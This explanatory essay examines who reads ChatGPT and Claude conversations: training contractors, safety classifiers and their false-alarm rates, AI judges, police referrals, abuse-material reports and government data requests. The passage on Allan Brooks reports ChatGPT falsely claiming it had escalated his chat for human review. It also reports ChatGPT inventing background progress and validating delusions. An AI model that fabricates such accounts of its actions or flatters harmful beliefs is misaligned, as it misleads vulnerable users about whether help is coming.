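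Constantin reads the case to mean that OpenAI can't escape this duty by arguing that a contractor doesn't know who wrote a prompt. But the case concerned an EU banking agency, and Constantin, not the court, applied it to ChatGPT. OpenAI could also answer that its help page did inform people. The question would then be whether a clause on a help page counts as informing users at the time they submit their prompts.

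In a case that predates the Project Lily report, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over personal data, including €9 million for processing it without an adequate legal basis. The regulator also ordered six months of public information advertising on Italian television and radio.

OpenAI trains on personal data under the "legitimate interests" provision of EU law, which lets a company use such data without consent if its reasons are good enough and people's own rights don't outweigh them. People can object, but only if they know what is happening, so clear notice matters more than it would if OpenAI asked each user for permission.

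OpenAI argues that models improve through "exposure to real-world problems and data", and that using real chats makes them safer as well as more capable. The rating task lends this some support. Real users leave things out, change their minds and paste in only part of an email, so contractors begin by working out what the user wants. They wouldn't need to do this if they had written the prompts themselves.

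OpenAI says that it increasingly uses synthetic data, including prompts that its models generate, and that this may help protect privacy. It could also ask for volunteers, but people who use ChatGPT as a therapist might be the least likely to agree. Their chats are probably where flattery does the most damage and where being read by a stranger would feel most intrusive. The potential damage is a reason to include some of those chats in the sample, but it doesn't justify leaving human readers out of the explanation of the setting. Mentioning them, as Gemini does, would probably lead some users to opt out, but OpenAI could keep testing with the chats of those who didn't.

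## What sends a chat to a safety reviewer

Opting out of training keeps a ChatGPT conversation away from Project Lily's contractors, but safety reviewers can still open it. These reviewers mostly read chats that software, a user or an investigator has singled out, so the chance that they see a chat depends heavily on its content. They will probably never read the chats of someone who only asks for recipes, but they may well read one that describes a plan to attack a colleague.

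### What the providers look for

OpenAI said in April 2026 that its automated systems examine what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers or reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer). Others only check content against a blocklist of forbidden items, or compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, which is called hash matching.

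When one of these systems flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it. If they decide on a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. An account can therefore be closed even if no classifier has flagged its chats. Users can appeal, and someone presumably opens the chat again when OpenAI reviews the appeal.

Sometimes a person starts the search for misuse. OpenAI's job advertisement *Abuse Investigator* describes an Intelligence and Investigations team that looks for misuse of the company's products, especially new types. A classifier for fake invoices, for example, is of little use against a new kind of fraud. Other teams use what the investigators learn to write policies and build safeguards that work at scale.

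Many safeguards don't need a human reader. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), software blocks replies that a classifier identifies as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router, a program that sends sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model. If the tone changes partway through a chat, a user might suspect that a human has taken over, even though the router has only switched models.

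Anthropic's and Google's access rules contain similar triggers, which the table sets beside OpenAI's.

| Trigger | Provider | What software does | Who reads the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply goes against the model's safety training | OpenAI | Blocks the reply | Nobody has to |
| A detection system flags an account or conversation | OpenAI | Passes it on for assessment | Trained staff |
| A user appears to be planning to harm others | OpenAI | Sends the conversation down a separate route | A small team |
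| A teenager whose parent has linked accounts shows acute distress | OpenAI | Detects the signs | Trained reviewers, who help decide whether to alert the parent |
| An upload looks like child sexual abuse material | OpenAI | Detects it with classifiers and blocklists | Reviewers, for images that a classifier marks |
| A classifier flags a Claude chat | Anthropic | May stop the reply or give the model extra instructions | Designated Trust & Safety staff, in some cases |
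| A user sends feedback on Gemini | Google | Collects the surrounding context | Specially trained teams |

### Harm to others and self-harm

According to its August 2025 post, OpenAI has a separate route for users who are planning to hurt someone else. A small team that knows the usage policies reads their conversations and can ban accounts. In the most urgent cases, OpenAI may also tell the police.

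OpenAI handled self-harm differently from harm to others. It had trained ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions and direct the user to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and it used classifiers to catch replies that broke those rules. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The post mentions human review only for harm to others, so if an adult told ChatGPT about a suicide plan, it may be that no person read the chat.

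OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It tells the parents only what they need to keep the teenager safe and does not show them the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive notices about them.

The alerts don't always arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on those failures in October 2026. That same week, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, had tested the teen version and found that its guardrails weren't working as OpenAI had described. The two articles probably concern the same tests, so they shouldn't count as independent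 evidence.

An alert can fail because the classifier misses the signs, a reviewer dismisses them, or nobody reaches the case in time. These failures look the same from outside, but hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix a classifier that misses the signs.

OpenAI had already admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content and let through some that should have been blocked. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering a threshold does little harm when flagged replies are simply blocked, since a false alarm annoys one user and takes up none of a reviewer's time. The burden is much greater when a person has to review every flag, including the false alarms.

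### How false alarms fill the queue

OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. Taken literally, this means a person looks at every flag. Whether a company of any realistic size could do that depends mostly on how often its classifiers flag harmless messages.

An example shows why. All of these figures are assumptions, not measurements of ChatGPT:

- Users send 2.5 billion messages a day.
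- 1 message in 100,000 contains a real threat.
- The classifier flags 90% of real threats (its recall).
- It also flags 0.1% of harmless messages.
- A reviewer spends two minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day.

There are then 25,000 real threats a day, of which the classifier catches 22,500. But 0.1% of the harmless messages is about 2.5 million, so almost everything in the queue is a false alarm:

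precision = 22,500 / (22,500 + 2,500,000) ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would open about 111 harmless messages for each real threat. Each reviewer can review 180 flags a day, so the company would need about 14,000 reviewers on duty every day of the week, or nearly 20,000 employees working five days a week.

The false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

| Harmless messages flagged | Flags a day | Precision | Reviewers on duty |
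|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 million | 0.09% | 139,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 0.9% | 14,000 |
| 0.01% | 272,000 | 8% | 1,500 |
| 0.001% | 47,500 | 47% | 260 |
| 0.0001% | 25,000 | 90% | 140 |

The number of dangerous users affects staffing much less than the false-alarm rate does. If real threats were ten times as common and the false-alarm rate stayed at the original 0.1%, the company would need about 15,100 reviewers instead of 14,000. The share of flagged chats that are real threats would rise to about 8%, so reviewers would find many more threats for almost the same amount of reading.

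The lower rows are too optimistic because they assume recall stays at 90%, but a threshold high enough to produce so few false alarms would miss more threats. A provider can also recheck the flags with a slower, more thorough model, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner.

If the careful model clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real threats, the queue shrinks from 2.5 million flags to about 45,000, which 250 reviewers can handle. Nearly half of the flags they read are then real threats. However, the two models together miss 4,750 threats a day, compared with 2,500 for the first model alone. The gain would also be smaller if both models made the same mistakes, such as flagging a scene from a crime novel as a confession.

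Other adjustments could lower or raise the estimate of reviewing time. If an angry user sends ten threats in a row, one reviewer can deal with all ten flags together. But reviewers are also supposed to look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and two minutes may not be long enough for that.

A "small team" could therefore plausibly handle threats to others only if software first discards nearly all the false alarms, or if many flags wait a long time for review. OpenAI's reviewers can mark a case as low priority, so at least some sorting happens after a chat is flagged.

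A classifier can score well on a test set and still be wrong about most of what it flags in live traffic. If half the messages in a test set were threats, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of about 95%. On the assumed live traffic, with the same error rates, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct. Precision on real traffic and the number of flags would help in judging the reviewers' workload. OpenAI's October 2025 overview describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time but gives neither figure.

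### How many users show signs of a crisis

The share of messages with real threats was an assumption, but OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. MPR News (2026) cites an autumn 2025 estimate that, in any given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

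OpenAI published a separate estimate for psychosis and mania in October 2025. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, gives it as 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%. These users showed "possible signs" of a mental health emergency, which do not amount to a diagnosis. The same person could appear in both estimates, so adding them could overstate the total.

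It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. According to The Observer, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it defines delusions associated with AI or detects them in conversations. Even members of its wellbeing advisory council don't know how it arrived at the psychosis figure. OpenAI has since said the estimates "come with uncertainty" and may change significantly as it learns more.

The base-rate problem applies here too. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users, it would produce about 560,000 cases even if none of the 800 million users were ill. Missed cases would lower the estimate. A careful method could keep both errors small, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's does.

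Safety classifiers have many chances to raise false alarms. MPR News mentions a survey in which 3 in 10 adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health. Many of them presumably write about sadness or fear without being in danger, and a classifier has to distinguish them from people who are in danger.

OpenAI would need about 6,700 reviewers, each reading for 30 hours a week, to spend ten minutes a week reading each of the 1.2 million users' conversations. Ten minutes might not be enough. One mother gave NPR, which produced the MPR News story, nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's exchanges with a chatbot, which would take 30 hours to read at a page a minute.

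### A team that could not keep up

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One of its subjects, Sarah, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

"Millions of messages" could refer to a day's queue or a year's, and the group may not read every message. But even a single backlog of one million would be a lot for a tiny group. A hypothetical team of 20, working at the pace in the earlier example, would clear 3,600 flags a day and take about nine months to finish, with no days off and no new flags.

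A backlog like that would make the order of reading very important. A team can reach most of the urgent cases quickly if the software ranks them well, but with poor ranking, a chat from someone in serious danger may wait behind several thousand horror stories. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban, but this doesn't limit how long a chat waits to be read.

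The investigation is good evidence that people at OpenAI read very private conversations, and that they could not get through the most alarming messages in time. That backlog makes live supervision of ordinary chats, such as requests for help with a cover letter, look very unlikely.

### Software that reads in place of people

Providers increasingly use language models to do reading that they could never staff. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses "AI judges", reasoning models that look through past ChatGPT conversations for mistakes by the chatbot. The method works as follows:

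1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It uses only chats from people whose settings allow OpenAI to use them for improving its models.
2. It considers whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. It scores the severity of the problem from 0 (none) to 7.
4. The models group similar problems and summarise each group.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one of them, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows and didn't suggest a backup. The user ran the code and lost all the data. The chat contained no violence or fraud for a classifier to detect, and the mistake became obvious only when the user complained.

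Human experts presumably read some real conversations, because OpenAI checked the judges against the experts' labels on a test set that came partly from real traffic. For other conversations, staff can work from the summaries and quotations. Sheahan writes that the findings may inform escalation "where appropriate", which could lead to a person opening a particular chat.

The judges improve as their underlying models improve. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at judging their severity. As with the classifiers, scores on a test set containing a lot of problem behaviour don't apply to live use.

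Anthropic's software for summarising chats has a related purpose but also looks for misuse by the user. At both companies, a model can go through a very large number of conversations while people see only a small part of the text. A provider can therefore truthfully say it monitors chats at scale even if its staff read hardly any of them.

OpenAI's judges work on old conversations, so they can't help the user whose data has just disappeared. Other software can affect what ChatGPT does next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

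Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a former partner, and on Thursday, in a new chat, asks how to find out where someone lives. On its own, the second request could come from someone sending a wedding invitation. If ChatGPT has a note about Monday's chat, it can refuse or try to calm the user down. The process OpenAI describes involves no human reader, though the user may think someone at OpenAI has been following both chats.

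In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spanning several chats, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent person with suspicion in a later chat, and the user may not know why.

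### The report that ChatGPT did not send

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about three weeks in May 2025 in a conversation with ChatGPT of more than a million words. The chatbot convinced him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

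Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT replied that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it wrote that the conversation was marked for human review as "a high-severity incident".

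ChatGPT had made this up. It had no way to request a human review and couldn't see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat. The claims were so insistent that Adler, who knew the company's systems, began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed by email that it had not.

A language model can write a convincing account of an escalation because it has learned how such accounts sound. The AI judges found a milder case of the same fault, in which ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, gave delivery times and invented progress while the user waited for hours. A chatbot's claim about whether staff are reading a conversation is therefore not evidence either way. ChatGPT, for example, cannot see the flags.

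Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He got an automated screening message, then advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next message said chatbots can make mistakes and encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad replies. He tried again, with files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone with the power to act had read them.

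User reports are supposed to catch what classifiers miss. In this case the report failed, even though the user was articulate, persistent and willing to hand over the entire transcript. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because it receives an enormous number of questions and its support staff often lack the training to deal with a crisis.

A shortage of readers was only part of the failure. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler had left OpenAI by May 2025, so he may not have known exactly how it used those classifiers at the time.

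But his explanation fits other reporting. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation while some users were becoming delusional. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. More investigators with the same instructions might not have found Brooks any sooner.

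Brooks's conversation lasted so long that even a reviewer who first opened it after a week could have prevented most of it. Adler told Nolan that people hope there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases", but that the human safety nets seemed not to have worked in this case.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Outside testing gives this some support. According to the Pulitzer Center, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o consistently validated the delusions, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 was consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. The improvement came with a new model, which suggests that it resulted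 from training rather than live reviewers.

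## Reports to the authorities and requests from them

A safety reviewer who finds a dangerous chat can ban the account, and in the most serious cases the provider may also tell the police. Chats reach the authorities in two other ways as well, neither of which requires a person at the provider to have read the conversation:

- In a referral, the provider itself decides to tell the police about a user. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe people reading the chat first.
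- US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. Software can recognise a known image, so a report doesn't prove that anyone read the conversation around it.
- When a government body makes a legal request, the provider's staff have to find the right account, but they can hand over the chats without reading them.

### OpenAI before and after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI used to refer very few users to the police. Press reports have put the number at 15 to 30 a year, though it is unclear which years this covers. The figure seems to come from a Wall Street Journal article by Georgia Wells, which AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates to 2 May. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, says in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, that in his time the team mainly reported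 child-exploitation material to law enforcement.

Privacy law explains some of this restraint. According to legal experts in the same article, US technology companies generally can't reveal private conversations without a judge's permission, except in cases involving child-exploitation images or emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In such an emergency, a company may call the police but doesn't have to. These rules apply to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

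On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier set off explosives in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. An OpenAI investigator found those messages only after the police had identified him. OpenAI then set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that receives automatic alerts about worrying users.

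In June 2025 the monitoring system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Management decided not to and banned the account. A spokesperson said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

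In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including children at a school. OpenAI contacted the authorities after the attack, and its chief executive apologised to the community in April.

The software flagged the user and people at OpenAI discussed the chats about eight months before the attack, so more human reading would probably have made no difference. A lower threshold for calling the police might have helped, though nobody can know what the police would have done with a report.

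OpenAI explained its criteria on 28 April 2026. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it further and assess the risk against "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

That is nearly the same test the spokesperson had cited, but OpenAI now says a case can meet it even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. For example, a user who spends a week writing about hating his colleagues and then asks where to buy ammunition could meet the test without naming a date. OpenAI did not list the structured criteria in its post, so it is hard to say whether Van Rootselaar's chats would have met them.

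### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier press figure. The more flexible criteria may explain much of the rise, but so could better detection, more users or greater caution after Tumbler Ridge.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company did not disclose:

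- which countries and agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned threats to particular people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compares with earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations the referrals came from

OpenAI also didn't say how many chats its staff had reviewed to find these cases, the figure that matters most for estimating how much people read. The referral count is compatible with staff opening about 20,000 chats in the quarter and referring one in every 100, or opening 2 million and referring one in 10,000.

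OpenAI promised to publish more data in a Community Safety Report in early 2027. It says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and as support it linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other about an arrest in Brazil.

The Florida case may be the one in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and his plan included places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and he was sentenced to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. The report may have prevented a murder, although the sentence of probation leaves some doubt about how close he came to killing her.

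### How a referral reached a Brazilian farmer

In the Brazilian case, which was referred to the authorities, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT for about two months about what police describe as a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message, published in BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but that the person had refused because the target was a child.

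OpenAI gave the FBI information about a Brazilian man, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The case then went to the Espírito Santo police, who arrested him in June. Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026) credits the FBI in its headline with identifying a plan to kill his son. Anyone counting referrals from press coverage could easily miss a case like this, because the headline may not name the provider.

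The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes the release to delays in the investigation. He was already in custody in June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a lot, because the meaning of a message such as "then I'd go to the school" depends on whether the chatbot had just asked the user to continue a story, tried to talk him out of it or suggested the school itself. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts have also questioned the limits of such evidence and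 stressed that the whole conversation needs to be examined.

Marple said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology, such as a chatbot supplying useful scenarios during a discussion of a mass shooting. A provider might prefer to leave the replies out for that reason. There is no evidence that the chatbot gave such help in the Brazilian case, but police who receive only the user's half of a chat can't rule it out.

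### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic made two referrals in late summer 2026 that drew press attention. In August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the case from The San Francisco Standard, which obtained the police report. The man wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. It also banned his account. He told the newspaper he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

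In the second case, on 26 September, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. According to her arrest report, as described in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged her statements, which went to a human review team because they were so severe. The team reported her to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September. She later said that she used AI like a "diary".

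In *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, Dellinger (2026) gives 1:07 a.m. on 27 September as the time of the second message, in which the woman wrote that she had a new gun. She could still use Claude about 20 hours after she first threatened to shoot people. Someone watching the conversation live would presumably have stopped it well before then. The San Francisco report took more than three days, over a weekend, even though the threat was against Anthropic's own chief executive.

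Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counts the Florida conversation as at least the third to reach police since August. On 8 December, Focal News reported in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) that there had been at least nine police reports that year about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices, five of them over threats in Claude chats. The Florida threat was to someone else, so adding it to those five gives at least six referrals over Claude chats. Focal News is a small local site, but it cites records for its count.

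Anthropic gave the police users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted some of those threats. It seems to have been more willing to report a doubtful threat against its own employees than OpenAI was to report Van Rootselaar. This difference may be reasonable, since a company has duties to its staff and knows where they work, but it means Anthropic's referrals may not show how it would treat a threat against a stranger.

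Anthropic's published rules allow for both approaches. Its policy on government requests has an exception for emergencies that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". Its privacy policy is broader. It allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", and that clause does not mention imminence. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what it may do but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold.

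Anthropic doesn't always show the police the messages, either. In the San Francisco case it refused, citing internal policy, according to The American Prospect, so officers had to judge the threat from the company's account of it. The magazine also quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". Its security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents it reported.

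### Reports of child sexual abuse material

OpenAI makes far more reports about child sexual abuse material than about violence. It made 126,597 reports about this material from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It sends them to the CyberTipline, a national reporting hub run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit.

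The clearing house passes reports on to police. In May 2026, for example, it sent a South Florida task force a tip from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, about a user of the social network X. Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026) reports that deputies arrested a 25-year-old man in July. The images appeared to be based on photographs of real children.

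It is unclear how many of OpenAI's reports follow human review. Nobody needs to look again at an image that hash matching recognises. Only a classifier can detect new images, and people review the ones it flags.

Four reviewers could handle this work if they only had to look at images that OpenAI ends up reporting. At two minutes each, 700 images a day would take about 23 hours, or about six hours per reviewer. False alarms would add to that, so the number of reviewers needed here depends on the classifier's precision too.

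In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. In a test on images that users had uploaded, the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. Reviewers would have roughly half as many images to look at.

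The company fal, an early outside user of the classifier, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Some of the other 28% may have been known abuse material rather than false alarms.

OpenAI is also adding warnings that interrupt ChatGPT users who try to find such material. It removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

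### What governments ask for

Under OpenAI rules that took effect in January 2026, US authorities need a warrant or equivalent to get the content of a user's chats. For other data, such as a name or payment details, a subpoena or court order can be enough. A subpoena is a formal demand that, unlike a warrant, often doesn't need a judge's approval.

OpenAI publishes the number of requests every six months. The latest total is more than double the one before.

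| Kind of request | What it covers | July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | Name, email address, payment details, transaction history | 224 | 146 (307 accounts) | 620 |
| Content | Text or files that the user entered or received | 75 | 62 (84 accounts) | 146 |
| Emergency | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | 10 | 1 (1 account) | 28 |

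The table excludes US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received 0 to 249 of these in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts.

OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in six months in response to content requests, about one for every 9.5 million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in autumn 2025. But a single account can hold years of conversations, so investigators may have had a lot to read.

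A request has to identify the account and the period it covers, and OpenAI hands over only the data specified. An employee could therefore export the right chats by date without opening them. In an emergency, OpenAI's staff have to judge whether the data is needed to prevent serious harm, but they may be able to do so from what the police tell them. OpenAI disclosed data in one of the ten emergency cases in late 2025 and doesn't say why it disclosed none in the other nine.

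Foreign police can sometimes use their own country's legal process, and otherwise have to go through a treaty or another channel between governments. Requests for content cover the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, so Brazilian investigators could in principle seek the replies missing from the farmer's file. If OpenAI still has them, obtaining them would largely settle the defence's objection.

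OpenAI tells users about a government demand before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids this or circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which a warning could endanger someone. It will also preserve data for 90 days if US authorities ask, and for another 90 if they renew the request. Investigators may still be able to get a chat that a user deletes during that time.

OpenAI now seems to refer users to the police more often than governments request chats from it. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and it received an average of 73 content requests a quarter in the first half of the year. The periods differ, and the same case can appear in both counts, because police who receive a referral may come back with a warrant for the rest of the conversation.

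### Too few reports or too many

Wells's sources told her that OpenAI's own employees had also raised alarms internally about the company's failures to alert law enforcement when users described plans for real-world violence.

A lawsuit in California makes a similar complaint. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it included a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. She says OpenAI warned none of those people. If her allegations are accurate, the human reviewers overruled a correct decision by the software.

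Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, much as banks do when a transaction may be linked to a crime. He also argues that a chat provides more information than a search for "how to bomb", since the user has usually written much more. He concedes that there are false alarms, including those caused by people who write fiction and researchers who invent threats to test the chatbot.

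OpenAI replies that a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who meant no harm. Particle News describes a case in Strasbourg that supports this worry. On 3 April 2026, after the FBI alerted the French authorities, an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Police searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions.

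The Strasbourg man had a history of psychiatric problems and was involuntarily hospitalised after his release from custody. Critics of reporting can say that armed police were the wrong people to send to a sick man. Supporters can answer that he got treatment, and that nobody knew he was unarmed until someone checked. I hesitate to call this simply a false alarm, and it shows that a failed prosecution is a poor measure of whether a referral was justified.

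Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, agrees with Marple that companies should act on threats, but he opposes a law requiring it because he thinks it "would make things potentially worse". He argues that if companies have to search on the government's behalf, courts might treat them as its agents, and their investigations could then become unreasonable searches under the US Constitution. Mike German, a former FBI agent, worries about the volume of reports, because police can do little with those that aren't timely, relevant and actionable.

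In May 2026, AI Law Wiki said that chatbot companies had no clear legal obligation to report users' plans for violence, and that the Journal's report might speed up congressional interest. The duty to report child abuse material gives some idea of how such a law could affect the number of reports. OpenAI files roughly 300 of those reports for every referral it makes at its recent rate. Threats are harder to judge than images, so a company facing penalties for missing a threat would probably send the police many doubtful cases, and officers would have to do much of the sorting that the company's reviewers do now.

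## Estimating the share of chats that people read

OpenAI has said how many users it referred to the police, but not how many chats its staff read to find them. Outsiders can only estimate the share of messages that people read, by dividing the number reviewers could plausibly read in a day by the number users send. For ChatGPT, this gives roughly 1 in 30,000, though the true share could easily be ten times higher or lower.

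### How much people write to chatbots

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry said the number had grown from one billion in two months. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg, also gave the 1.2 billion figure on 3 December and said that more than 100 million of these users pay. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the total at more than 900 million.

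The latest count of messages is much older. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by economists at OpenAI and several universities, reported that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.5 billion a day. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a roundup by the marketing company Superlines, still lists 2.5 billion as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed.

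That number is almost certainly too low now. In the 2025 study, the average user sent about 26 messages a week, and at that rate 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion a day. The average user may also send more messages now. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. But new users keep joining, which pulls the average down.

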